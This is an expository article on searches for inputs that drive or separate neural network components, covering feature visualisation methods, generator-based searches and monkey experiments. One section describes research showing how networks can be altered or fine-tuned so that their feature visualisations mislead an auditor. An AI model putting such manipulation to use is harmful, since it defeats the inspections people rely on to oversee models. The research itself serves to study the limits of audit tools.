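# Generative search for inputs that drive or separate the internal components of neural networks

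## Responses, representations and the search for informative inputs

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long chain of intermediate calculations. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that govern those calculations, and nobody decides in advance what any one calculation will be for. Researchers can find out what a calculation is for by presenting inputs, recording how some internal part of the network reacts, and using the results to determine the next inputs. This is a closed-loop search. It is also a generative search when a trained model makes the inputs, so nobody has to pick them from a collection.

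Neuroscientists searched by hand for stimuli that drive neurons long before anyone tried this on artificial networks. In 1959 David Hubel, Torsten Wiesel and their co-workers found a neuron in a cat's visual cortex that fired strongly for a bar of light, but only at certain positions and orientations. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, take that experiment as the model for their work on artificial neurons. Xiao and Kreiman (2019) write in *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* that finding the right stimulus for a neuron traditionally depended on "insights from previous studies, intuition, and luck". Researchers automate the search mostly to avoid relying on luck.

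### Components and their responses

A component is any internal part of a network whose response one can measure. Its response, or activation, is the number or list of numbers it produces for a given input. The smallest component in common use is the neuron. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. An image network applies the same set of weights at every position in the picture, and the resulting grid of responses is called a channel. The neurons at one depth make up a layer, and the layer's response is a vector with one entry per neuron.

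In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. One family of neurons in an early layer responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron to a different orientation. As the picture rotates, one neuron gradually stops responding while the next one starts. Other neurons respond to dog heads in any pose. Neurons like these look easy to interpret, since a high activation in a curve neuron, for example, means there is a curve at a particular place and angle.

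A high response generally shows only that the input matches the neuron's weights. It doesn't show which part of the input matched, or whether the rest of the network uses the result. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for saying that a neuron represents the word "blue". The response should be high at "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and forcing it up or down should shift the model's output towards or away from blue things. A search over inputs can provide evidence only about the first condition, because the second requires an intervention inside the network.

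### Superposition, features and populations

Many neurons respond to several different things. Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In images that researchers optimised to drive this neuron, whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts appear separately. Olah and colleagues point out that this is evidence against the neuron responding to something subtle that cats and cars have in common.

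In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a very small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), so each neuron gives one response per token. One of the 512 neurons responds to inputs as different as academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to request a web page).

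Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes them from faceted neurons, which respond to different things with a shared meaning. A neuron that responded to knives, forks and spoons would be faceted, because all three are cutlery, while one that responded to dice and poetry would be polysemantic. The distinction is subjective for now, and people have to make the same judgement whenever they decide what the images produced by a search have in common.

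The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features (distinct properties of the input) than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of responses instead of its own neuron. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in a small network that had to store five features in two numbers, and varied how often each feature occurred. When features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

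Suppose the pentagon's five arrows have length one and are 72 degrees apart, with the first along the horizontal axis. When only the second feature is present, the horizontal coordinate is cos 72°, or about 0.31, the same as if the first feature were present at 31% of full strength. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. It does little harm while features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together, and a later ReLU can cut small false readings to zero. With more dimensions, a network can represent many more features with little interference. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. With so many directions and so few neurons, most neurons will register a part of several features.

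Whether large models use superposition is still an open question. Barez and colleagues class it as a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons alone don't establish it. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one neuron that either fires or doesn't, and four equally common features that never occur together, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires for the first feature only, the model gets that token right and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for the first two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that responds to two features, even though nothing here is in superposition. Whether or not superposition is the cause, a search for inputs that activate a polysemantic neuron can miss some of what the neuron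 responds to, as when a search on 4e:55 finds a cat but not a car.

One response to the trouble is to look for better components. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes a layer's response vector **x** and computes from it a longer list of numbers *f*ᵢ, most of them zero. From these it rebuilds the original vector:

**x** ≈ **b** + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

Here **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and **b** is a constant. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the size of the *f*ᵢ, which keeps most of them at zero. Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion response vectors and looked most closely at one that splits the 512 neurons into 4,096 features. It has separate features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text, among other things. A human rater who did not know which were which scored the features as much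 easier to interpret than the neurons, according to *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary of the work by its developer, Anthropic.

A sparse autoencoder feature, like a neuron, yields a number for every input, so a search can treat the two alike. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, write both as a score *s*(*x*) on an image *x*. But the feature is partly a product of the autoencoder. Barez and colleagues report that retraining the same autoencoder from a different random start often recovers fewer than half the features. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10–50% of the features may be dead, meaning they almost never respond, and a search on one of those will probably find nothing. A feature can also give zero on an input that has the property it represents. For example, a feature for words that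 start with S may not respond to "short" because a narrower feature for that word responds instead.

The other response is to leave the neurons mixed and read many of them together. In the pentagon, the second and fifth features have the same horizontal value, 0.31, but can be distinguished by their vertical values, 0.95 and −0.95. This also works in real networks. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) starts from an image neuron that responds to apples, sports scenes and net-like patterns. Clustering the responses to the images that activated it most yielded two directions, each of which responded cleanly to one of the kinds of picture the neuron had mixed. Neuroscientists have long studied such population codes, which are one reason a component may be a whole layer or cortical area.

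### The four parts of a search

Any closed-loop search needs a source of candidate inputs, a measurement of the responses, an objective that scores the responses, and a rule that uses the scores to choose the next candidates. *The VEP Booster* (2024) describes a clear example. An image generator makes pictures, and a volunteer looks at them while electrodes on the scalp record brain activity (EEG). A decoder scores each picture by the strength of the desired signal, and another program uses the scores to produce the next latent codes, the vectors from which the generator makes its pictures.

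The search uses a generator because the space of possible images is enormous and nearly all of it is random noise. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. A latent code has far fewer, and the generator turns almost any code into something that resembles a natural image, so the search can vary the code instead of the pixels.

In an invented example, a generator draws a patch of animal from a latent code of two numbers between 0 and 10. The first number sets how curved the outline is, and the second sets how furry the surface is. The experimenter wants to drive component A and also records a second component, B, without using its responses. The experimenter does not know that A's response equals twice the curvature plus the fur, while B's equals the curvature plus twice the fur.

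| Round | Latent code (curvature, fur) | Response of A | Response of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2) | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | (6, 3) | 15 | 12 |
| 1 | (3, 7) | 13 | 17 |
| 1 | (5, 6) | 16 | 17 |
| 2 | (5, 3) | 13 | 11 |
| 2 | (6, 6) | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | (6, 7) | 19 | 20 |
| 2 | (6, 2) | 14 | 10 |

The four codes of the first round are random. The objective is A's response, and the rule keeps the two best codes, (5, 6) and (6, 3). It makes two new codes by swapping numbers between them, which gives (5, 3) and (6, 6), and two more by nudging each of them at random, which gives (6, 7) and (6, 2). Two of the four new codes are worse than both parents, but the rule will drop them. The best response has risen from 16 to 19, and the third round would start from (6, 7) and (6, 6).

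### Networks, brains and stand-ins

The rule in the example is a crude genetic algorithm that uses only the responses. Better searches are possible in an artificial network. The experimenter can read every response exactly, and the same input gives the same response each time. Anthropic adds that one can record all the neurons at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test any input. The experimenter also has the gradient, which gives, for each number in the input, how much the response would change if that number rose slightly. One backward pass through the network computes all 150,528 of these slopes for a picture. Activation maximisation, the oldest search method for artificial networks, follows these slopes uphill.

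Experimenters cannot compute gradients through a brain or measure its responses exactly. An EEG electrode records the summed activity of a great many neurons, and the recording differs each time the same picture is shown, so experimenters have to average over repeats. At one picture per second, an hour allows 3,600 showings, which is enough for only 360 pictures at ten repeats each. Xiao and Kreiman therefore paired an image generator with a genetic algorithm. The method produced strong stimuli for neurons in the visual cortex of macaques, and they then studied its behaviour at length on units of artificial image networks, where trials take almost no time.

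*MindPilot* (2026) uses EEG from human volunteers to guide the pictures it generates from round to round. Other searches never measure the brain inside the loop. *NeuroVolve* (2025), for example, scores each candidate by the scanner response that a trained model predicts for small volumes of brain tissue. Such a surrogate model is fast and free of noise, and the search can use its gradients. But the search then finds an input that drives the surrogate, and only a new recording can show whether it also drives the brain.

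### Driving one component and separating two

The search in the table aimed to drive one component, which is the simpler of the two aims. If it had continued, it would have reached the code (10, 10), where A and B both respond with 30. A search on B would have ended at the same picture. Someone who compared the two pictures would conclude that A and B do the same thing.

The second aim is to find a separating input, one that drives A while suppressing B. The search stays the same except that it now scores each code by A minus B. In the first round, the four codes score 0, 3, −4 and −1. The code (6, 3) now ranks first and (2, 2), the weakest picture for A, ranks second, while (5, 6), the best for driving A, drops out. The search ends at (10, 0), a smooth round shape for which A gives 20 and B gives 10. This result reveals the part that curvature plays in A.

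A collection of ordinary photographs might never have shown this difference. Suppose that curved outlines and fur always occur together in the photographs, so that the codes are (2, 2), (5, 5) and (8, 8). Both components then respond with 6, 15 and 24, and no number of such pictures will distinguish them. Real correlations are imperfect, but the difference can still be hard to detect. If two components each have variance 1 and correlate at *r*, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − *r*), which is 0.1 at *r* = 0.95. Independent measurement noise with a twentieth of the variance of each component's own signal is enough to equal that, which is a serious problem in a brain. An artificial network has no such noise, but the inputs that would reveal the difference are still rare in the collection or missing from it.

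*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) makes the same point about whole networks. Two accurate image classifiers must agree on most test images because both give the right label, but they can do so for different reasons. Suppose owners photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wildlife with better equipment. One classifier could tell pets from wild animals by their bodies, and another by traces the camera leaves in the image. The two would behave alike on ordinary photographs.

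*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) provides experimental support by comparing six models of how different two faces look to people. On a systematically chosen set of faces, the human judgements were very reliable, but all six models came close to the best score that the noise in those judgements allowed, and the differences among them were small and mostly insignificant. On faces synthesised to make the models disagree, one model did significantly better than the other five, and a second synthesised set gave the same result. These experiments compare complete models with human behaviour, so they don't show that the approach works on two components inside one network, but the reason that ordinary inputs failed to separate the models also applies to components.

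A separating input may not exist. Golan and colleagues note that if two models assign exactly the same regions of image space to the two classes in question, no image can make them disagree. Likewise, no input can separate two components that respond identically to every possible input. When a search finds no separating input, that result alone does not show whether none exists, the search stopped too early, or the generator could not produce the right image.

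## Activation maximisation on pixels

Activation maximisation needs no generator. It keeps the network's weights fixed, adjusts the numbers of the image *x* directly, and looks for the image with the highest score:

x* = argmax [ s(x) − λR(x) ]

Here *s*(*x*) is the component's response. *R*(*x*) is a regulariser, a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The search starts from random noise and repeats one step, usually a few hundred times:

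x ← x + η [ ∇s(x) − λ∇R(x) ]

Here ∇ is the gradient and η is the step size. Researchers call the resulting picture a feature visualisation. The response usually has many peaks, so the search climbs one near its starting point, and a new random start can produce a different picture. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, uses this randomness to reveal different aspects of what a network has learned.

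In the last layer of a classifier, *s* can be either a class's raw score *z*, called a logit, or its probability, which the network computes by dividing e^*z* for that class by the sum of e^*z* over all classes. Zhu and Cangelosi maximise the logit, because a search on the probability can succeed by lowering the other classes' logits without raising the chosen one. This makes a search on the probability a crude search for a separating input.

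Erhan, Bengio, Courville and Vincent introduced activation maximisation in 2009. Until then, people had looked for a unit's strongest inputs among the images they already had. Erhan and his colleagues hoped that the optimised pattern would be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing", but doubted that units in higher layers would have a simple representation once images got larger. Around 2015, several groups added penalties and random transformations to the search. In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined these additions with optimising over waves instead of pixels. Their version, the Fourier method described below, became standard.

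### Why plain ascent produces noise

With λ at zero, the search usually ends in an image that looks like television static but makes the component respond strongly. This can happen because the effects of many tiny changes add up. Suppose the slopes average 0.01 in size over the 150,528 numbers of a colour image. Moving every number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, in whichever direction helps raises the response by about 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or 5.9, and hardly anyone would notice the change. The helpful direction often differs between neighbouring pixels, so further steps build up static rather than a shape.

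Zhu and Cangelosi trace the static to gradients with large components at high spatial frequencies, meaning fine patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel. Natural images consist mostly of coarser patterns. The same kind of ascent can produce adversarial examples, which look normal to a person but which the network misclassifies. The component therefore does respond to the static, which is not a malfunction of the search. A regulariser reduces that response somewhat to produce a picture that people can read.

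### What each regulariser does

The earliest regularisers favour smooth images. One common penalty, total variation, can be written as the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which is large for static and zero for a uniform patch. A rise in brightness from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty if it happens between two pixels, but only 0.1 if it is spread over ten equal steps, so the penalty also discourages real edges. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) points out that blurring the image after each update has the same drawback. A bilateral filter smooths the image but preserves its edges. A separate penalty on the squared pixel values keeps the search from pushing pixels to extremes.

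Random transformations discourage static without a penalty. At each step, the search shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random, then adjusts the image to increase the response to the altered copy. Over many steps, it maximises the average response, E[*s*(τ(*x*))], over the possible transformations τ. The effect of static tends to depend on the exact position of its pixels, so it is lost when they move, whereas a dog's face is still recognisable after shifting a few pixels.

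Any image is a sum of waves of different fineness, and the Fourier transform lists the strength and position of each. With the Fourier parameterisation, the 2017 method adjusts this list, *z*, instead of the pixels, and builds the image as *x* = F⁻¹(*w* ⊙ *z*), where F⁻¹ is the inverse transform and the weights *w* are larger for coarse waves. Under plain gradient ascent, each wave changes in proportion to the square of its weight, so a wave with a tenth of the weight changes a hundredth as much per step. This only slows the growth of fine waves, so they still build up if the gradient keeps strengthening them.

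High-frequency patterns returned in newer networks. Fel and colleagues report that the 2017 method needed about a dozen transformations for VGG, an older image network, and failed on recent networks however many it used. On a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and combines information across them, the optimised images had far more energy at high frequencies than photographs do. The transformations also lowered the logit the method could reach. On FlexiViT, another vision transformer, the average was 12.4 without random transformations and 3.22 with them.

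### MACO: fixing the strength of every wave

Fel and colleagues replaced the weights with a hard constraint, in a method they call MACO. Each entry of the Fourier list has a magnitude *r*, the strength of the wave, and a phase φ, which sets where its crests fall. MACO first averages the magnitudes over a large set of photographs, which it has to do only once. It then holds *r* at these averages and lets the search change only the phases:

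φ* = argmax E[ s(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}))) ]

At each of 256 steps, MACO builds an image from the current phases, takes a random crop of about a quarter of it, adds a little noise, and adjusts the phases to increase the activation. It changes only the phases, based on experiments in which people recognised objects mainly by phase. The strength of each wave stays fixed at its usual value in photographs, so fine waves cannot grow too strong, there is no λ to tune, and the search has half as many numbers to adjust. MACO also averages the pixel gradients over the whole run and uses the result as a transparency mask, which fades out the parts of the image that had little effect on the activation.

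MACO's images transfer better to other networks than the Fourier method's. Fel and colleagues optimised images for ResNetV2's classes and tested them on six other classifiers. These assigned 82–97% of MACO's images to the intended class, compared with 20–64% of the Fourier method's.

They also tested whether the pictures help people, with 174 participants recruited online. Each participant predicted how an output unit would respond to two copies of a photograph, each with a different part hidden behind a square. Beforehand, one group saw images of the unit made with the standard Fourier method, two groups saw MACO images (with or without the mask), and a control group saw nothing. Both MACO groups chose the right copy significantly more often than the Fourier group, which did not do significantly better than the control group.

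Fel and colleagues concede that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation. If a network relies on an unnatural cue, showing that cue may require an image with an unnatural spectrum, which MACO rules out. Carloni concludes that simple activation maximisation is not sufficient for networks that classify medical scans, and found that accuracy could rise while the generated images became harder to interpret.

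### VITAL: matching the responses to real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches an image's responses to those of about 50 reference images instead of maximising a neuron's response. For a class neuron, the references are random photographs of the class, and for an inner neuron they are the image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph. The method adjusts a new image until the channels in several layers have the same distribution of responses to it as to the references.

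The method compares sorted responses. Suppose a channel responds to four positions in the generated image with 9, 1, 8 and 7, and that its sorted responses to the reference photographs average 0, 1, 2 and 9. The method pairs the two sets in order, from lowest to highest, which gives the four positions the targets 9, 0, 2 and 1. The mean squared error is (0 + 1 + 36 + 36)/4, or 18.25, nearly all of it from the 8 and the 7. The photographs contain one strong match for this channel and the generated image contains three, so the gradient removes two of them. Plain activation maximisation doesn't penalise the extra matches, and often covers the image with copies of the same motif.

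For inner neurons, VITAL also multiplies each response by a relevance score before matching. The reference patches for a neuron that responds to animals' ears often contain grass, and matching every channel equally would add grass to the generated image. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the neuron and divides its response among the earlier units that contributed to it, so the grass gets little weight. Small penalties on total variation and the magnitude of pixel values reduce the remaining noise.

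ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's class images to the right class, compared with 29.4% for MACO. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognised 66.6% of VITAL's images, compared with 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. Some of VITAL's images still failed. The ambulance and the vacuum cleaner were jumbled, and the scorpion was unrecognisable on one vision transformer.

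Fifty-eight volunteers, most of them aged 25 to 34, took part in a user study with three parts:

- Ten questions named a class and asked how well each method's picture reflected the word, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).
- Ten questions showed patches that strongly activate an inner neuron and asked, on the same scale, how well the pictures reflected them.
- Nine questions showed a single picture without a label, and the volunteer described it in a word or short phrase. A text encoder then measured how close the answer was to the name of the class.

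Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL received about ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 as the other methods in the first two parts. In the third part, VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods, and its fifth percentile was near 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others.

These results show that people can recognise what VITAL's pictures show, but they are weaker evidence that the pictures explain the network. The second part tested whether a picture resembles the patches that activate a neuron most, and VITAL builds its pictures to match the network's responses to such patches. In the third part, VITAL started from photographs of the same class that the volunteers had to name, so a method that summarised those photographs well would have scored highly even if it revealed little about the neuron.

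A second study, with 42 people, followed the hidden-square design that Fel and colleagues used. For inner neurons, people chose correctly 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the Fourier method. If each person answered three questions per method, as the design implies, VITAL's lead over MACO is eight answers out of 126. Görgün and colleagues give no score for people who saw no pictures, so it is hard to tell how much any method helped.

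The reference images also limit what VITAL can find. When Görgün and colleagues mixed 20 images from outside the class into the references, CLIP's recognition rate fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. VITAL can't reveal a preference that its reference images don't contain, even though revealing such preferences was one of the original reasons for optimising images.

### The best input can be an untypical one

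A more fundamental objection is that, even when a picture is easy to read, the input that activates a component most may be quite unlike the inputs that normally activate it.

That does no harm if the component is simple enough, such as one that computes a weighted sum of the pixels. The best image of a given contrast is then the pattern of weights. A photograph whose cosine with that pattern is 0.2 gets a fifth of the maximum response, and only 4% of its energy (0.2 squared) lies along the pattern. The best image looks nothing like the photograph, yet it reveals everything about the component. There is no such guarantee with a nonlinear component. Photographs may never take its response above 10, and the features that raise it from 10 to 40 may be unrelated to those that raise it from 2 to 6.

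Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, checked whether this happens in InceptionV1, using Fourier images for ten of its classes. They reasoned that if an optimised image of a cat explains how the network processes cats, it should activate much the same units in the layers leading up to the output as photographs of cats do. They correlated the responses to optimised images and photographs in each layer. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the responses to optimised images and to photographs of the same class were only about as similar as the responses to two photographs from different classes. The similarity rose only in the last third.

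Differences in edges and colours in the early layers would be acceptable, but the middle layers respond to textures and parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should match real ones there. The experiment covers only the Fourier method and the output units of one network. It remains unclear whether MACO or VITAL would do better, though VITAL probably would because it is designed to match intermediate responses.

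### Networks altered to show the wrong picture

Geirhos and colleagues also built networks in which the pictures are false. They took a unit *F* that responds to feathers and a unit *D* that responds to donuts, and trained a small classifier *E* to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images from any stage of an optimisation. Three more units combine them:

B = max(0, D − kE),  C = max(0, F + kE − k),  A = B + C

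The constant *k* is larger than any response of *D* or *F*. For a photograph, *E* is 1, so *B* is zero and *A* equals *F*. During activation maximisation, *E* is 0, so *C* is zero and *A* equals *D*. Unit *A* therefore responds to feathers in photographs, while its feature visualisation shows a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues used one such circuit for each unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 to shuffle all the visualisations, and with a small change they made units show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the classifier *E* was right 99.49% of the time. A second method needs no classifier. It adds units with a threshold too high for any photograph in the training set to activate them. Optimised images still activate these units because they usually produce much larger responses. This method gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the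 same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

Fine-tuning only adjusts a network's existing weights, so it is harder to spot than additional circuits, which someone inspecting the network's structure might notice. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) describes a fine-tuning attack on a ResNet-50 that shifted the visualisation of the "wolf spider" neuron towards a picture of a Dalmatian. The attack preserved the network's accuracy better than a rival attack, ProxPulse.

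These demonstrations are on particular networks, and each requires someone who has access to the model and wants to deceive. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that such a situation may rarely be plausible. The possibility still matters to an auditor who uses feature visualisations to examine a company's model, because the company could have prepared the model for that inspection.

### What the theorems prove, and the replies

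Geirhos and colleagues then proved a general limit on how well a person can predict a component's response to a new input. They assumed that the person knows the component's lowest and highest responses and the inputs that produce them.

Knowing a component's response at its two extremes doesn't determine its response in between. Suppose a component takes a single input between 0 and 1, and its response is 0 at input 0 and 1 at input 1. The response might stay at 0 until the input reaches 0.5 and then climb to 1, or it might climb to 1 by 0.5 and stay there. At input 0.5 the response is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so any prediction from the extremes alone is off by at least 0.5 in one of them. Guessing 0.5 for every input has a worst-case error no larger than that.

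The proof extends this to neural networks, including those trained to minimum loss, and to functions that only increase. Even for convex functions, which are much more restricted, the error can reach a quarter of the range. The person also can't be sure whether the response to a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Of the function classes considered, only constant functions and straight lines in one variable can always be predicted perfectly.

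The theorem shows that such pictures can't guarantee a correct reading. For every component that a person reads correctly, there is a possible component with the same extremes that the same person would misread. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces components that would be misread, and they accept that people in some experiments predicted responses from such pictures at better than chance.

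Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" by itself, and described it as a building block to combine with other tools. Their main argument for it was that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely appears alongside the cause in photographs, as grass appears alongside ears. The theorems don't refute this argument for a component that responds in roughly the same way to optimised images and to photographs, but the layer-by-layer comparison suggests that we can't assume a component does so.

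Geirhos and colleagues recommend the method for forming hypotheses about a component but advise against using it to confirm them. They also found some evidence about where it can work. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they compared how much the gradient changed direction during the ascent with how well people had predicted the units' responses in an earlier experiment. Units whose gradient turned less at the start tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The correlation was weaker when they averaged the change in direction over all 512 steps.

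## Searching the latent space of an image generator

The pixel methods keep static out of an image with penalties, constraints or statistics copied from photographs. A search can also leave the pixels alone and adjust the latent code *z* of a generator *G*:

z* = argmax s(G(z))

The search still scores each candidate by the component's response, and every candidate is now an image that *G* can make. This rules out most static, but it may also rule out some images that would drive the component strongly.

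### Following the gradient through the generator

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) carried the gradient back through the image to the generator's input code. The slope for each number in the code is the sum, over all pixels, of the pixel's slope times how much the pixel changes per unit increase in that number. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have slopes of 4, −2, 4 and −2. A search over pixels brightens two and darkens two, which is how static begins. If raising a number in the code by 1 brightens each of the four pixels by 1, that number's slope is 4 − 2 + 4 − 2 = 4, so a search over codes raises it and brightens the whole patch.

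Their generator belongs to a family called DeePSiM, which Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox trained to run part of an image classifier, CaffeNet, in reverse. A photograph produces 4,096 responses in fc6, a late CaffeNet layer, and the generator learned to rebuild the photograph from them. Training rewarded images that resembled the photograph, both in their pixels and in the responses they produced, and that another network could not tell from real photographs. The generator's latent code is a list of 4,096 fc6 responses.

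Nguyen and colleagues subtracted a small penalty on the length of the code, 0.005‖*z*‖, and kept each number in the code between zero and three standard deviations, as measured on photographs. This limit improved the images substantially. They also tried generators that reverse earlier layers. These generators rebuild photographs more accurately, but searching with them produced images covered in repeated fragments. Each number in an early layer's code affects only a small area of the image, so probably nothing coordinates the areas to form, say, one robin instead of four.

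The realism of these pictures might come more from the generator than from the neuron. To check, Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes of photographs and an altered copy of each class. They cut the altered photographs into quarters and shuffled them for one network, recoloured them for another and blurred them for the third. The same generator then produced shuffled, recoloured or blurred objects for the neurons of the altered classes, and mostly normal ones for the rest. DeePSiM can therefore produce images quite unlike its training photographs when the neuron responds strongly to them.

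The method draws the faces of people and animals badly, and its images got worse the more the network under study differed from CaffeNet. Nguyen and colleagues also chose their search settings by how the images looked, and found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognisable the image was.

Two of their smaller experiments are relevant to comparing components. In the first, the images found for the Indian and African elephant neurons were almost impossible to tell apart. When the search maximised the class probability instead, which also rewards lowering the other classes, distinctive patterns appeared, though nobody could fully interpret them yet. In the second, they searched for images that drive two neurons at once. Adding the two responses often failed because the search drove only the easier neuron, so they subtracted a penalty on the difference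 between the responses. For the "prison" and "candle" neurons, this produced a prison at night, a kind of image that a search on the prison neuron alone had not revealed.

### One round of a genetic algorithm

*Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) searched DeePSiM's codes with a genetic algorithm, which needs only one response per image, because gradients can't be computed through a monkey's brain.

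1. **Scoring.** Each round had 40 codes. The generator turned them into images, and the monkey saw each one for a tenth of a second. The score was the number of spikes the neuron fired between 70 and 200 milliseconds after the image appeared, minus its background activity.
2. **Selection.** The ten codes with the highest scores went into the next round unchanged. The algorithm also picked parents from all 40 codes on the basis of their scores.
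3. **Recombination and mutation.** It made 30 new codes by mixing numbers from different parents and changing some of them at random.

The ten surviving codes are tested again in the next round, so a code that survived only because of a chance burst of spikes is soon eliminated. A session lasted one to three hours and ran for up to 250 rounds, or about 10,000 images.

### One round of CMA-ES

A genetic algorithm stores a population of codes. CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, stores a description of where good codes are likely to be, and draws a fresh set from it each round:

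z = m + σ N(0, C)

Here *m* is the centre of a cloud of codes, σ is its overall width, and N(0, *C*) is a random vector from a normal distribution with mean zero, whose covariance matrix *C* sets the shape of the cloud.

Take the invented generator with two numbers, curvature and fur, and component A, whose response is twice the curvature plus the fur. Suppose that CMA-ES started from a centre of (4, 4.5) and drew the codes (2, 2), (6, 3), (3, 7) and (5, 6), which score 6, 15, 13 and 16. It selects the best two, (5, 6) and (6, 3), and moves the centre to their average, (5.5, 4.5). A's response at the centre rises from 12.5 to 15.5. (The full method gives better codes more weight in the average.)

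Next, CMA-ES updates the shape. The steps from the old centre to the two selected codes are (1, 1.5) and (2, −1.5). Multiplying the two numbers in each step gives 1.5 and −3, which average −0.75, so the cloud should tilt slightly towards codes that raise one number while lowering the other. Two codes are weak evidence, so CMA-ES mixes the new estimate with the old shape. Only a pattern that recurs over many rounds then changes the cloud much. The width grows when the centre keeps moving in the same direction and shrinks when its moves cancel out. CMA-ES has no separate mutation step because the random draw already varies the codes.

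CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the scores. *Discovering new robust local search algorithms with neuro-evolution* (2025) gives this as a reason that it copes well with noise, since an extremely high score has no more effect than any other score ranked first. The drawback is the size of the covariance matrix *C*. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022) notes that time and memory grow with the square of the number of dimensions, and that performance drops. For a code of 4,096 numbers, *C* has about 8.4 million distinct entries, while a session with a monkey yields perhaps 10,000 scores.

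### Which search works better

Artificial units allow a fair comparison of search algorithms because each algorithm can start afresh on the same unit. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) compared the genetic algorithm with two alternatives that sampled codes around a moving centre. One estimated the gradient from small changes to the code, and the other was a relative of CMA-ES. When responses were free of noise, the genetic algorithm did better in the early and middle layers of CaffeNet and worse in the late ones.

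They then added noise like that of a real neuron, so that a good image produced 20 spikes on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. The genetic algorithm now did at least as well as the other algorithms in every layer they tested. Even with only 5 spikes for a good image, its images beat the best photograph for about half the units, except in the last layer.

That comparison did not include CMA-ES itself. Wang and Ponce (2022) tested it in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, and a version of it did best both on artificial units and in 12 paired experiments on two monkeys.

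All these algorithms work with any score computed from the responses and any generator that takes a code. For example, *MindPilot* applies crossover and mutation to the codes of a diffusion model. A genetic search can also find images that separate the human visual areas V1 and V4.

### How strong the images are

In one example from Xiao and Kreiman, the activation of CaffeNet's goldfish unit was 30.67 for the best of 10,000 random photographs and 40.55 for the best of more than 1.4 million. The search reached 72.42 after testing 10,000 generated images.

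Ponce and colleagues had made the same comparison for 400 CaffeNet units in four layers, and most of the generated images activated their unit more strongly than any of the 1.4 million photographs did. They then ran 46 experiments in six monkeys, using electrodes that each picked up one neuron or a small group at a site in the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual region where many neurons respond to objects and faces. Throughout each experiment, they mixed ordinary reference images with the generated ones to check whether the neuron was becoming more or less active in general. The response to the generated images rose significantly in 45 of the 46 experiments, while the response to the reference images stayed about the same or fell slightly.

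Generated images outperformed natural ones less consistently in the brain. The strongest responses to the two kinds of image differed significantly in 25 of the 46 experiments, and the generated image drew the stronger response in 24 of those. In the other 21, the responses did not differ significantly, even though the comparison used only hundreds or thousands of natural images rather than millions.

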